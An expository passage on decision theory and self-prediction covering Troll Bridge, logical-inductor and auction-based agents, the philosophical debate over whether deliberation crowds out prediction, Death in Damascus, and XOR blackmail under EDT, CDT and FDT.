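The rule against giving an action zero probability can also cause a failure. In *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, an agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely and 0 for not crossing. If it crosses for a dumb reason, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

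Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to everything its logic can prove. It crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, and stays if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if they are tied. The troll counts the zero-probability rule as a dumb reason to cross. The agent becomes certain that crossing would be a disaster, when it would be sensible to weigh a small risk of crossing for that reason against a gain of 10. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

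1. Suppose that X is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. Since X is provable, the agent expects −10 from crossing, and it expects 0 from staying.
3. So it didn't cross because of the expected payoff. It must have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of zero.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. This shows that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

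The agent stays where it is, and would do so even if the explosion took only a millionth of a point off its score, because it is certain the explosion would happen if it moved.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also counts exploring as a dumb reason to cross. According to the post, an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. The post leaves out the derivation for this case. An agent that learned only from rewards and never looked for proofs could keep crossing if it started out optimistic enough.

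Step 2 requires the agent to act on whatever is provable, but a real agent can act only on the proofs it has found so far. *Troll Bridge* replies that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds, and that it will eventually find this one. In an ordinary logical inductor, traders help bring prices in line with what is provable, because once someone has proved X, a trader can profit without risk by betting on X, and can bet enough to move the price.

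A logical inductor could avoid this by limiting the size of bets, so that a proof of X doesn't always persuade the agent. *passing troll bridge* describes a design that seems to let the agent cross, though its author couldn't quite prove one of the steps. The author calls the design "horribly hacky" and expects the real solution not to use exploration. Oddly, the agent crosses only because its inductor prevents traders from collecting a guaranteed profit. If the inductor were improved to let them collect it, the agent would stop crossing.

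One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The reader argued that an agent that requires proof would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe, which would mean proving that its own logic was consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the agent had better not cross. Demski replied that an agent shouldn't judge an action by assuming that it would have to be insane to take that action. A chess player who did this might reject a good move because it looked insane, when it looked insane only because she had already rejected it. To judge the move, she has to work out what would follow from it on the board.

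Yudkowsky and Soares regard a problem as unfair if it punishes an agent for how it decides instead of what it does, as the troll does. This unfairness might excuse the agent for failing to get the 10, but it doesn't justify the agent's certainty of an explosion. Demski allows that the problem may be too hard. He sees it as a catch-22, since an agent without the chicken rule is vulnerable to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

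### Paying for promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid assigning values to untaken actions at all. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and each time it chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
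- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money and can't bid as high next time. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one with little money can eventually bid again.

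In the five-and-ten problem, suppose a hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of 1. The prediction is correct every time the agent tests it, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be 1, and since its estimates can't stay above its rewards, the agent must take the $10 nearly every time. The rich trader could keep the agent from taking the $10 in Garrabrant's market by making bets that were never settled. It can't do this in the auction, because a hypothesis can't win by predicting a low reward for some other option.

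The method also handles a case that an agent with perfect knowledge cannot. Option 1 gives a reward of 0.5. Option 2 gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses option 1, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose option 1 would know that option 2 was worth 1 and would switch, so it couldn't have known it would choose option 1. The auction agent judges option 2 only by the rewards it has received from choosing it. Those are always 0, so the agent settles on option 1.

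The agent also does well in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is perfect. Taking one box then always pays a million dollars, so the agent learns to do it. But this guarantee depends on what the option pays when the agent tests it. In Garrabrant's example with the inductor's prediction, taking the $5 yields 0.105 if the inductor predicted it and 0.005 if it didn't. A hypothesis that recommends the $5 and estimates its payoff at 0.1 will fail if the agent tests it on days that the inductor can't predict. So this agent too may settle on the $10.

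The same issue arises between two such agents. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a pair of them can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. But the agents in the proof coordinate their behaviour. When one tests a tempting hypothesis, the other responds with the action that gives the tester the least reward, so the hypothesis fails. If the tests surprised the other agent, the tester would gain by betraying it. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and other pairs may end up betraying each other.

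Some theories of learning require an agent to randomise to minimise its regret, the difference between the reward it received and the reward the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this requirement. In one of their examples, the agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 receives 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, since option 2 would have given 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has zero regret, because both options then give 0.25, but minimising regret in this way reduces its reward by two thirds.

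The theory's guarantees apply only in the long run and don't specify how an agent should make a single important decision. The tests are also a form of exploration, so the agent can still test a hypothesis that predicts a large reward for something deadly.

### Agents that predict themselves as part of the world

In more recent work, the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. Much of this work starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI, however, treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it tries to predict.

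Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent that uses a single distribution to predict both its actions and its observations. Each action then counts as evidence about the world, because hypotheses that predicted the action well gain weight. This can interfere with learning. In the simplest environment they consider, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its choice. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns this rule.

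The result assumes that an adversary picks a sequence of actions that no computer program could produce. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence. They also show that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment. They favour a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. This agent can predict its own actions because they come from the same class of processes as everything else it considers. A computer can approximate one such oracle more closely the longer it runs, but the agent is still far beyond what any practical computer could run.

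*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, for groups of agents that each predict their own actions and everyone else's. Such an agent can notice that others resemble it and treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. It cooperates with an identical copy in the prisoner's dilemma because it expects the copy to make the same choice. The agents expect some similarity from the start, because their prior favours simple worlds and a world with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

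If each agent gives some weight to the true description of the world, including itself, its predictions become accurate over time. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents then approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. But an agent can accurately predict what happens and still have false beliefs about actions that nobody takes. An agent that always takes the $5, and correctly predicts that it will, could apparently be in such an equilibrium while believing that the $10 is worthless.

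## Must someone who is deliberating be uncertain what they will choose?

Eve took the $1 because she was certain that she would. Several philosophers and decision theorists argue that nobody can be in her position, because a person who is still choosing between two options can't be certain which one she will take. Some of them go further and hold that she can't even assign probabilities to her options. Isaac Levi, who has defended the idea at greatest length, summarized it as "deliberation crowds out prediction." Unlike MacKay's claim that a choice is indeterminate until the person makes it, this thesis allows onlookers to predict the choice and rules out prediction only by the chooser.

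### A weak and a strong thesis

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probability at all. Rabinowicz lists Schick (*Self-Knowledge, Uncertainty and Choice*, 1979) among the supporters of the weak thesis. The main defenders of the strong thesis are Wolfgang Spohn, in a 1977 paper, and Levi, in *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice* (1989). Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, adds Itzhak Gilboa (*Can Free Choice Be Known?*, 1994), whose version concerns how theorists should model rational agents.

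Both theses apply only to the choice a person is making now. Levi thinks she can predict what she will do next week in the same way she predicts what other people will do. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he also says she can be certain that she will take one of her options, as long as she isn't certain which.

The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for things that depend on the choice when they imply a probability for the choice itself. In Newcomb's problem, box B is 99% likely to be full if the agent takes one box and 1% likely to be full if she takes both. Suppose she thinks the box is 70% likely to be full. If p is her probability of taking one box, then 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.7, so p is about 0.70. A defender of the strong thesis must therefore say that she has no opinion about how likely the box is to be full until she has decided.

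Game theorists often assume that every player knows that all the players, including herself, are rational. If she can also work out what a rational player would do, she knows what she will do, which the weak thesis rules out. Rabinowicz thinks game theory could drop this assumption without losing much, at least for games in which everyone moves once. To choose well, a player needs to believe that the others are rational, but she needs no belief about her own rationality.

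### The betting argument

Decision theorists often measure a person's probabilities by the bets she would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $200 if it rains tomorrow, and she would be equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Her betting rate for rain is the price divided by the prize, or 45%, and on this approach that is also her probability of rain. The rate should be the same for a ticket with a smaller prize.

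Spohn argued that nobody has a betting rate for an act that she is deciding whether to perform. Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument, which goes like this for a choice of wine:

1. A diner is choosing between red and white, and the white is worth $4 more to her.
2. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she chooses red. If she buys it and chooses red she gains $5, which more than makes up for the worse wine. So she buys the ticket and drinks red.
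3. If the ticket costs $4 and pays $6 instead, she would gain only $2. So she turns it down and drinks white.
4. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases. If she had a betting rate for choosing red, she would accept both tickets or neither.
5. She therefore has no betting rate for choosing red. If probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability for it either.

A person who bets on rain can't affect the outcome, but the diner can win her bet by choosing what to order. The odds therefore don't matter to her, and she only needs to ask whether the gain is worth changing her order.

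Rabinowicz replies that this assumes she is certain to choose red once she has bought the ticket. If she had doubts, she might refuse to risk $10 for a gain of $5. She could be certain if she knew that she always takes the better option and could tell which one it was. But then she could predict her choice, so the weak thesis would be false, and Spohn can't want his argument for the strong thesis to depend on that.

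A revised argument doesn't need certainty. When someone offers the diner a good enough ticket on red, she thinks she will probably buy it and then have a reason to choose red, so the offer raises the probability it was supposed to measure. But the same is true of a ticket on what she will drink next month, so the argument would show that people have no probabilities for their future choices, which Levi doesn't accept. He could reply that we should imagine her forgetting about the ticket as soon as she buys it, so that it gives her no motive next month. This doesn't help to measure her probability for tonight's choice, because she decides about the ticket and the wine at the same moment.

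Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating person has no betting rates for her options, but denies that she therefore has no probabilities for them. His reason is that a bet is only one way of revealing how strongly someone believes something, and some bets affect the outcome being bet on. Hájek, for example, is highly confident every night that he will fall asleep, but if a million dollars depended on it, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, likewise blames Levi's conclusion on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

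Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't affect the diner's motives. The diner agrees to trade a ticket on red at a fixed price, but the other party decides whether she has to buy it or sell it, and she has no idea which. Suppose the ticket pays $10 if she chooses red, which she thinks is 40% likely. If the price is above $4 she expects to lose by buying, and if it is below $4 she expects to lose by selling, so a cautious person who judges offers by their worst case will agree only if the price is exactly $4. The agreement gives her no reason to prefer either wine, because she doesn't know which one would win her money. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this ignorant of what the other party will ask for, so the method has little practical use. But it does connect the diner's probability to a possible bet.

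The strong thesis therefore still holds as a claim about betting rates, but the betting argument doesn't establish it for beliefs. The argument is irrelevant to the weak thesis.

### Levi's argument from the rules of choice

Levi's own argument starts from the weak thesis. He says that an option isn't open to a person if she is certain she won't take it. He then argues that if she had probabilities for her options, they would have to be zero for all but the best options. Only the best options would then be open to her, so a rule telling her to choose well could not forbid anything. Since such rules are supposed to be able to forbid something, Levi concludes that she has no probabilities for her options.

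Levi again uses a bet to show that the worse options would have a probability of zero. Suppose red is now the better wine, and a ticket costs $10 and pays $10 if the diner chooses red. If she buys the ticket and chooses red, she gets her $10 back, and this is better for her than choosing white without the ticket. Levi infers that she is willing to pay $10 for the ticket, so her betting rate is 1 for red and 0 for white.

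Rabinowicz objects that the diner is willing to buy the ticket and choose red, but not necessarily to buy the ticket on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he isn't sure he will change lanes. Similarly, if the diner is even slightly unsure that she will choose red, a ticket that can at best return her $10 is a bad buy.

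Hájek disputes the idea that a deliberating agent would have to be certain of choosing well, since people have plenty of evidence that they sometimes don't. Even if she were certain that she would take the best option, she might not yet have worked out which one it was, and until she did, she would give the other options some probability. This is logical uncertainty about her own decision procedure. Levi could reply that an ideally rational person would see the answer immediately, but as Hájek says, such a person wouldn't deliberate at all.

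Hájek also questions what it means for an option to be open. A diner who is certain that she will choose red can still choose white, in the sense that nothing would stop her. White is closed to her only if "open" means "compatible with everything she is certain of", which is how Levi uses the word. The weak thesis is then true by definition, so it doesn't show what a person can believe while she makes up her mind.

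### Do these probabilities have any use?

Spohn also had a simpler argument. A person chooses the option she likes best, no matter how probable it is, so the probabilities of her options play no part in the choice and there is no point in attributing them to her.

Joyce agrees with part of this. In a passage quoted in *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019), he says it is always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. But he also thinks that people can form beliefs about their own acts while they deliberate, and that any plausible account of freedom requires this. These views are consistent because someone can believe they will do something without that belief justifying the choice.

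Rabinowicz adds that a useless belief isn't necessarily harmful. If the diner had good evidence yesterday that she would order red, opening the menu gives her no reason to discard it. Her probabilities could even save her time, since she needn't think hard about an unattractive dish she almost certainly won't order. Hájek imagines someone choosing between jobs at two universities when one of them raises its offer by $10,000. She would naturally think she had become more likely to accept that job, even though she was still deciding.

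Hájek also points out that the strong thesis makes probabilities disappear and reappear. Suppose a man thinks this morning that he is 50% likely to order red wine tonight. On the strong thesis, he loses that probability when he starts to deliberate and has one again when he finishes, though neither change is a response to evidence. The thesis also rules out probabilities for other events that depend on the choice. If a husband is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a probability that she will worry.

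Liu and Price think it is harmless for someone who is deliberating to have no definite probability for what they will choose. They compare this to an airport arrivals board, which shows no times while its flaps are turning, but nobody thinks this shows a problem with the idea of an arrival time. They also imagine Miss Marple, who is 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. She learns something new over lunch and spends the afternoon thinking about it in the garden. During that afternoon, it would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, and no other number is clearly right. Deliberation also involves revising one's opinions, so we should expect a similar gap while someone is deciding what to do.

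This makes the strong thesis less strange, but it doesn't explain why choosing in particular should rule out prediction. To explain that, Liu and Price turn to what philosophers call transparency. When someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I normally answer by considering the weather, not my own mind. Their example for choices is a guest at a bed and breakfast whose host asks whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order it. He can answer the second question only by deciding whether to have toast. His phone might predict his order from his past breakfasts, but it wouldn't be answerable for the order as he is.

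On this account, a deliberator can know what she will do, but only by making up her mind, not by weighing evidence about herself. Liu and Price concede that the strong thesis is false if we count a half-formed intention or a remembered estimate as a probability. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2018), they argue that Joyce's dispute with Levi is mostly about how to use words like "probability". Their concession gives Hájek much of what he wanted, because the strong thesis is now about where a deliberator's probabilities come from rather than whether she has any.

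Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis, which is that someone deliberating cannot rationally take into account evidence about what they are likely to do. Showing that everyone has probabilities for their options would not refute this version, because it only restricts how people use those probabilities.

### Being certain and still having to decide

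People sometimes seem right to consider evidence about themselves when deciding what to do. In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) discusses what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. A potential whistleblower might decide to come forward partly because she is sure she won't lose her nerve.

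Hieronymi agrees that predicting and deciding are different. A tennis player can predict that she will lose because her opponent is better, or she can decide to lose because she wants to save her strength. The prediction answers the question of whether she will lose, and the decision answers the question of whether to lose, so one can't replace the other. Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you, credibly, that it will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. Even if you believe them, you will still have to decide to walk, for some reason such as wanting fresh air.

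But Hieronymi argues that a person can be certain of a decision that she hasn't yet made. For example, a woman might be thinking about adopting a child. Her best friend is confident that she will, and she trusts her friend completely, so she is confident too. She still hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, she has no need to set the prediction aside, and her trust in her friend will probably grow.

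Hieronymi argues that a future can be certain and still depend on a decision. The adoption is certain, but only because the woman will decide on it, so it would be absurd for her to sit back and wait for it to happen. Hieronymi thinks the objection that a certain future leaves nothing to decide confuses being certain with being beyond one's control. An uncertain future can also be beyond one's control, as when someone with a genetic condition has a 30% chance of a fatal illness and can do nothing to change it.

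Even if no one trusts a friend completely, 99% confidence is enough to refute the strong thesis. Nothing in the example suggests that she can deliberate only because of the remaining 1% of doubt, so the weak thesis looks doubtful as a general claim about deliberation.

Philosophers more often discuss unhappy cases. Professor Procrastinate has good reason to write a book review but predicts that if he agrees to write it, he never will. In the handout for her talk *Decision and Prediction*, Hieronymi argues that his problem is that his prediction and his reasons point to different futures, and only one can happen. Using a prediction about himself isn't the problem, since the whistleblower does that too. He could raise the stakes so that he does finish the review, or decline so that somebody else writes it, but he shouldn't treat the prediction as if it made the decision for him.

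Eve's case fits this diagnosis. Her certainty harmed her only because she couldn't properly value an option she was sure she wouldn't take. The adopting woman can be just as certain what she will choose without being harmed by it, because she compares her options on their merits.

### When a prediction changes which option is better

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow uses "foreknowledge" only for knowledge of the future that the future events themselves cause, such as news from a reliable oracle or a time traveller. Knowing that you will cook mapo tofu tonight doesn't count. Gallow argues that a person with foreknowledge of what her choice will lead to poses no new problems for causal decision theory, though some philosophers think she poses a special one.

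In one of Gallow's examples, which involves no oracle, you may take either the left box or the right box, and both contain the same amount. An accurate predictor put $100 in each if it foresaw that you would take the left box, and $10 in each if it foresaw that you would take the right. If you think it 50% likely that you will take the left box, you expect to find $55 in either box. If you think it 90% likely, you expect $91. Your prediction of your own choice changes how much you expect to get, but it never makes one box better than the other, so CDT is indifferent between them. EDT recommends the left box, because taking it would be evidence that each box contains $100. Gallow thinks that EDT treats control over your beliefs about the money as control over the money itself. A friend who could see into the boxes would see no reason for you to pay extra for the left one.

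Gallow treats a case with an oracle in the same way. Santa has left two gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The oracle tells you that you will put a decorative sticker on the gift that contains the toy. The sticker can't move the toy, so CDT is again indifferent about which gift you put it on, even though it is tempting to choose your own.

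In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978, the prediction does affect which option is better. A woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or go to Aleppo, and she will die if she and Death are in the same city. He chose his city yesterday by predicting where she would be, his predictions are perfect, and he can't change his plans. In the version that Levinstein and Soares use, survival is worth 1,000 to her and the journey is worth −1.

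| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| She goes to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

Her choice can't affect where Death is, so a causal decision theorist compares the rows using her probability that he is in each city. Death predicts perfectly, so her probability that he is in Aleppo has to equal her probability that she will go there. If she is sure she will stay, she is sure he is in Damascus, and going looks better by 999. If she is sure she will go, staying looks better by 1,001.

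### Deliberation that revises its own forecast

Brian Skyrms developed a model of deliberation for problems of this kind in 1990, and Frank Arntzenius and Joyce later used it to extend causal decision theory. The result is known as deliberational causal decision theory. Far from excluding probabilities for one's own acts, it consists largely of revising them:

1. The agent starts with some probability for each option.
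2. She uses these probabilities to work out how good each option is. Averaging the results, weighted by the same probabilities, gives the value of her present state of indecision.
3. She becomes somewhat more confident that she will take any option that is better than this average, and less confident that she will take the others.
4. She repeats the calculation with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

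Suppose the woman in Damascus begins 10% confident that she will go. Staying is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and going is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 1 = 899. The average, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to choose each, is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 899, or about 180. Going is worth far more than that, and she thinks of herself as someone who takes the better option, so she raises her probability of going.

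She shouldn't simply decide to go, because she has learned something new from the calculation. If she is now more likely to go, Death is more likely to be in Aleppo. If her probability of going rises to 30%, staying is worth 300 and going 699, so going still looks better, though by less. If it rises to 60%, staying is worth 600 and going 399, and she starts to lean back towards staying.

Let q be her probability of going. Her deliberation settles when the two options are equally good:

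1,000q = 1,000(1 − q) − 1

The solution is q = 0.4995, which means she thinks it 49.95% likely that she will go and 50.05% likely that she will stay. She then calculates that each option is worth 499.5. She has to adjust these probabilities gradually to reach the solution, because if she became certain at each step that she would choose the option that looked better, she would switch between the two cities forever.

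This example counts against Spohn's claim that such probabilities have no role. If the woman had no probability for going, she would have none for Death being in Aleppo, and she couldn't use causal decision theory to work out which option was better. Hájek makes the same point about causal decision theory in general, and it is hard to reconcile with Joyce's 2002 claim that nothing in the theory requires agents to predict their own acts. Joyce is right about Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is causally better whatever the predictor has done, but no option in Death in Damascus is better wherever Death is. His warning about the fallacy still holds, since the woman treats her likely choice as evidence of where Death is, not as a reason to make that choice.

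The weak thesis is true of this woman, because she stops preferring either option once she is certain she will choose it. But her uncertainty comes from the problem and from how she compares her options. An EDT agent would reason that if she stays she will die (a payoff of 0), and that if she goes she will die and also pay for the journey (a payoff of −1). An FDT agent would reach the same figures by supposing that Death's prediction varies with the output of her decision procedure. Both can be certain they will stay, and that certainty gives them no reason to change their minds.

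### How does she finally act?

At the end of her deliberation, the causal agent has a belief about what she will do, but she still has to act. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce says she may rationally go or stay. Arntzenius thinks the theory determines only what she should believe, not which acts are rational. Levinstein and Soares find this unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action.

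She could leave the choice to a mental coin that sends her to Aleppo 49.95% of the time. She can't foresee how the coin will land, but in this version of the problem Death can. Her uncertainty therefore doesn't make her unpredictable to him, and she dies whichever way it lands. She knows this throughout, even while she values each option at 499.5. The price of the journey has surprisingly little effect. If it cost 200 instead of 1, the same equation would still give her a 40% probability of going, though the journey wouldn't save her.

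If she doesn't use a coin, something else has to settle her choice. Suppose she feels herself leaning towards Aleppo. This is evidence that she will go, and therefore that Death is there, which makes staying look better again. In *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (2012) holds that an agent can rationally choose something she knows she will regret, provided her estimates reflect all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. If she notices her final leaning, it seems to be part of that evidence, and taking it into account would restart her deliberation.

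A causal agent in Damascus can act if the last step happens without her noticing it in time. Liu and Price imagine a machine that makes random choices by unplugging its own processor and tossing it like a coin. The machine can't consider evidence about how the toss will come out, because it needs the processor to do so. The agent may need a similar moment in which she can't observe what she is about to choose. The model of deliberation leaves open when that moment should come and what should then determine her choice.

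## Does uncertainty about one's own choice protect against manipulation?

The woman in Damascus gains nothing from being unsure where she will go, because Death knows anyway. But swordsintoploughshares claims that this kind of uncertainty protects an agent in other situations. According to the post, an FDT agent doesn't know her decision until she has made it, and removing her uncertainty would expose her to "psychopathic pest control workers". Chris_Leong asked in the comments what the phrase referred to, and nobody explained. The phrase is almost certainly a joke about a decision problem in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, which the post uses as its reference.

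### A letter about termites

In this problem, called XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He then drafts a letter stating that either she has termites or she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, but not both. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or".) He predicts how she would respond, and sends the letter only if the statement is true. The predictor can't cause or remove termites, so he isn't threatening her.

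Suppose that the chance of termites is 1% and that his predictions are perfect. What happens to the homeowner depends on how she would respond to the letter:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If she would refuse, she loses an average of $10,000 (1% of $1,000,000). If she would pay, she loses the same $10,000 to termites plus $1,000 in 99% of cases, for an average total of $10,990. Paying never prevents damage and only changes when the letter arrives.

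An EDT agent pays anyway. She has received the letter and believes it, so she concludes that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, and that if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Paying would be much better news, so the predictor can collect $1,000 from every EDT agent whose house has no termites. In the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, the victim is an artificial agent that plays the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million.

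The trick also works if the predictor sometimes errs. In a conversation published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares says that 99% accuracy is enough, and that 51% could be enough if the termites cost enough more than the payment. With 99% accuracy, the EDT agent would put the chance of termites at about 0.01% if she paid and 50% if she refused, so she would pay. With 51% accuracy, paying would lower her expected damage by only about $800, so she would keep her $1,000. She would pay if termites cost twice as much.

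### Why an FDT agent refuses

A CDT agent refuses because paying has no effect on termites. An FDT agent also refuses, but she reasons about what would follow if her decision procedure returned "pay" or "refuse" in response to the letter. The predictor has modelled that procedure, so the procedure's output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. Her average loss would be $10,990 if it returned "pay" and $10,000 if it returned "refuse".

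Soares explains this by listing the four possible combinations of having termites or not and getting the letter or not. If she would refuse to pay, the only consistent cases are those in which she has both termites and the letter, or neither. If she would pay, the only consistent cases are those in which she has one without the other. She can choose which pair is consistent, but she can't change how often termites occur. Paying $1,000 would only ensure that she gets the letter when her house has no termites.

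Soares's anonymous correspondent found this suspicious. Never paying might be the best strategy at the start, but once the letter has arrived, paying seems to guarantee that there are no termites. Soares replied that she shouldn't reason from the fact that the letter has arrived. Before sending it to a house without termites, he explained, the predictor has to imagine her reading it there. If she would refuse to pay, the letter would be false, so he can't send it. She gets no letter in a house without termites because she would refuse to pay if she got one.

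If an FDT agent receives the letter, she can infer that she has termites. This is bad news, but she loses nothing by getting the letter and learns about the problem early.

### What does the protecting?

Being unsure of her choice does not protect an EDT agent from the letter. Whatever nonzero probabilities she gives to paying and refusing, she calculates that her house is sound if she pays and has termites if she refuses, so paying looks $999,000 better.

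Knowing more about herself doesn't help her either. In other problems, philosophers have defended EDT with the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a craving for cigarettes. Someone who already feels the craving learns nothing more about their genes by smoking, so EDT gives them no reason to abstain. In XOR blackmail, the letter connects termites with the payment itself, not with an inclination to pay that she could notice first. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay even with perfect self-knowledge, and even if she knew in advance that she was going to pay.

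Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only way to stop the EDT agent from paying is to reduce her probability of paying to zero, so that she can't evaluate that option. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that even this would work. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says that many people deny that an option with zero probability has an undefined value, and he sees no reason to rank an undefined value below every number. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the agent is safe only when she is certain what she will do, which is the reverse of the post's claim.

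| | Unsure of her choice | Certain that she will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Refuses, on Yudkowsky and Soares's account |
| CDT | Refuses | Refuses |
| FDT | Refuses | Refuses |

Being certain of her own choice doesn't endanger the FDT agent. In the formal version of the theory, she evaluates a possible output by setting her procedure to that output, which overwrites whatever she believed about what she would choose. When Yudkowsky and Soares work through another problem, they don't specify how likely she initially thinks her own output is, because it makes no difference. A homeowner who had known for years that she would refuse could make the same comparison, and the predictor still couldn't profit from her.

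So CDT and FDT agents are safe because of how they compare their options. FDT compares whole policies for responding to the letter. An agent that gets its comparisons from proofs or conditional probabilities may need to be uncertain about its choice to compare policies properly, but an uncertain agent that makes the wrong comparison still loses its money.

This partly answers Chris_Leong's question about why an agent can't just throw away harmful self-knowledge. The FDT agent sets aside the arrival of the letter, not a belief about her choice. An EDT agent who discarded every belief about what she was going to do, but still took the letter as given, would pay.

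### What the FDT agent assumes about herself

Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, also says that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, without giving a reason, that the agent is certain she follows FDT, and hold this fixed whatever she supposes. To imagine paying, she therefore has to imagine that FDT recommends paying. But FDT is a mathematical function, so if it actually recommends refusing, she has to suppose something mathematically false.

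He sees several difficulties with this. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so she could derive spurious counterfactuals, such as that box B would contain a round square if FDT recommended taking both boxes. It is also unclear how much else she should imagine to be different. If she supposes that FDT gives a different answer in this problem, she may have to suppose that it also does so in other problems, and FDT might then recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

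The supposition also extends to other people. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So under FDT he should have children. A reader objected that if each generation's choice were guaranteed to match the next, the family could never have begun. Schwarz replied that he meant the connection to be only probable.

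He suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays in this situation". Such agents could exist, so the supposition isn't impossible. It also gives the right answer about the termites if the homeowner evaluates it as she would have before the letter came. Agents who pay lose $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for those who refuse. Protection against the letter therefore doesn't depend on FDT's special assumption.

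### Choosing what an agent believes about itself

A better argument for the post's claim concerns agents whose choices depend on what they conclude about themselves. Eve, the EDT agent who feared cosmic rays, could be confident of taking either the $1 or the $100, and she would then take whichever she expected to take. Soares describes putting an EDT agent in her position as controlling its behaviour by telling it facts about itself.

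Suppose a man offers Eve a choice of $1 or $100 and keeps whichever she leaves. He tells her that she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her brain. If she believes him, she takes the $1 and he keeps the $100. His statement is true because she did not take the $100, so he can do this every day without lying, and Eve will never catch him in a mistake.

Even a tiny chance of choosing the $100 on its merits would protect her, so the man has to remove nearly all of her doubt about her choice before he can profit. A CDT or FDT agent doesn't need that doubt, because she would take the $100 whatever he told her, and his statement would be false.

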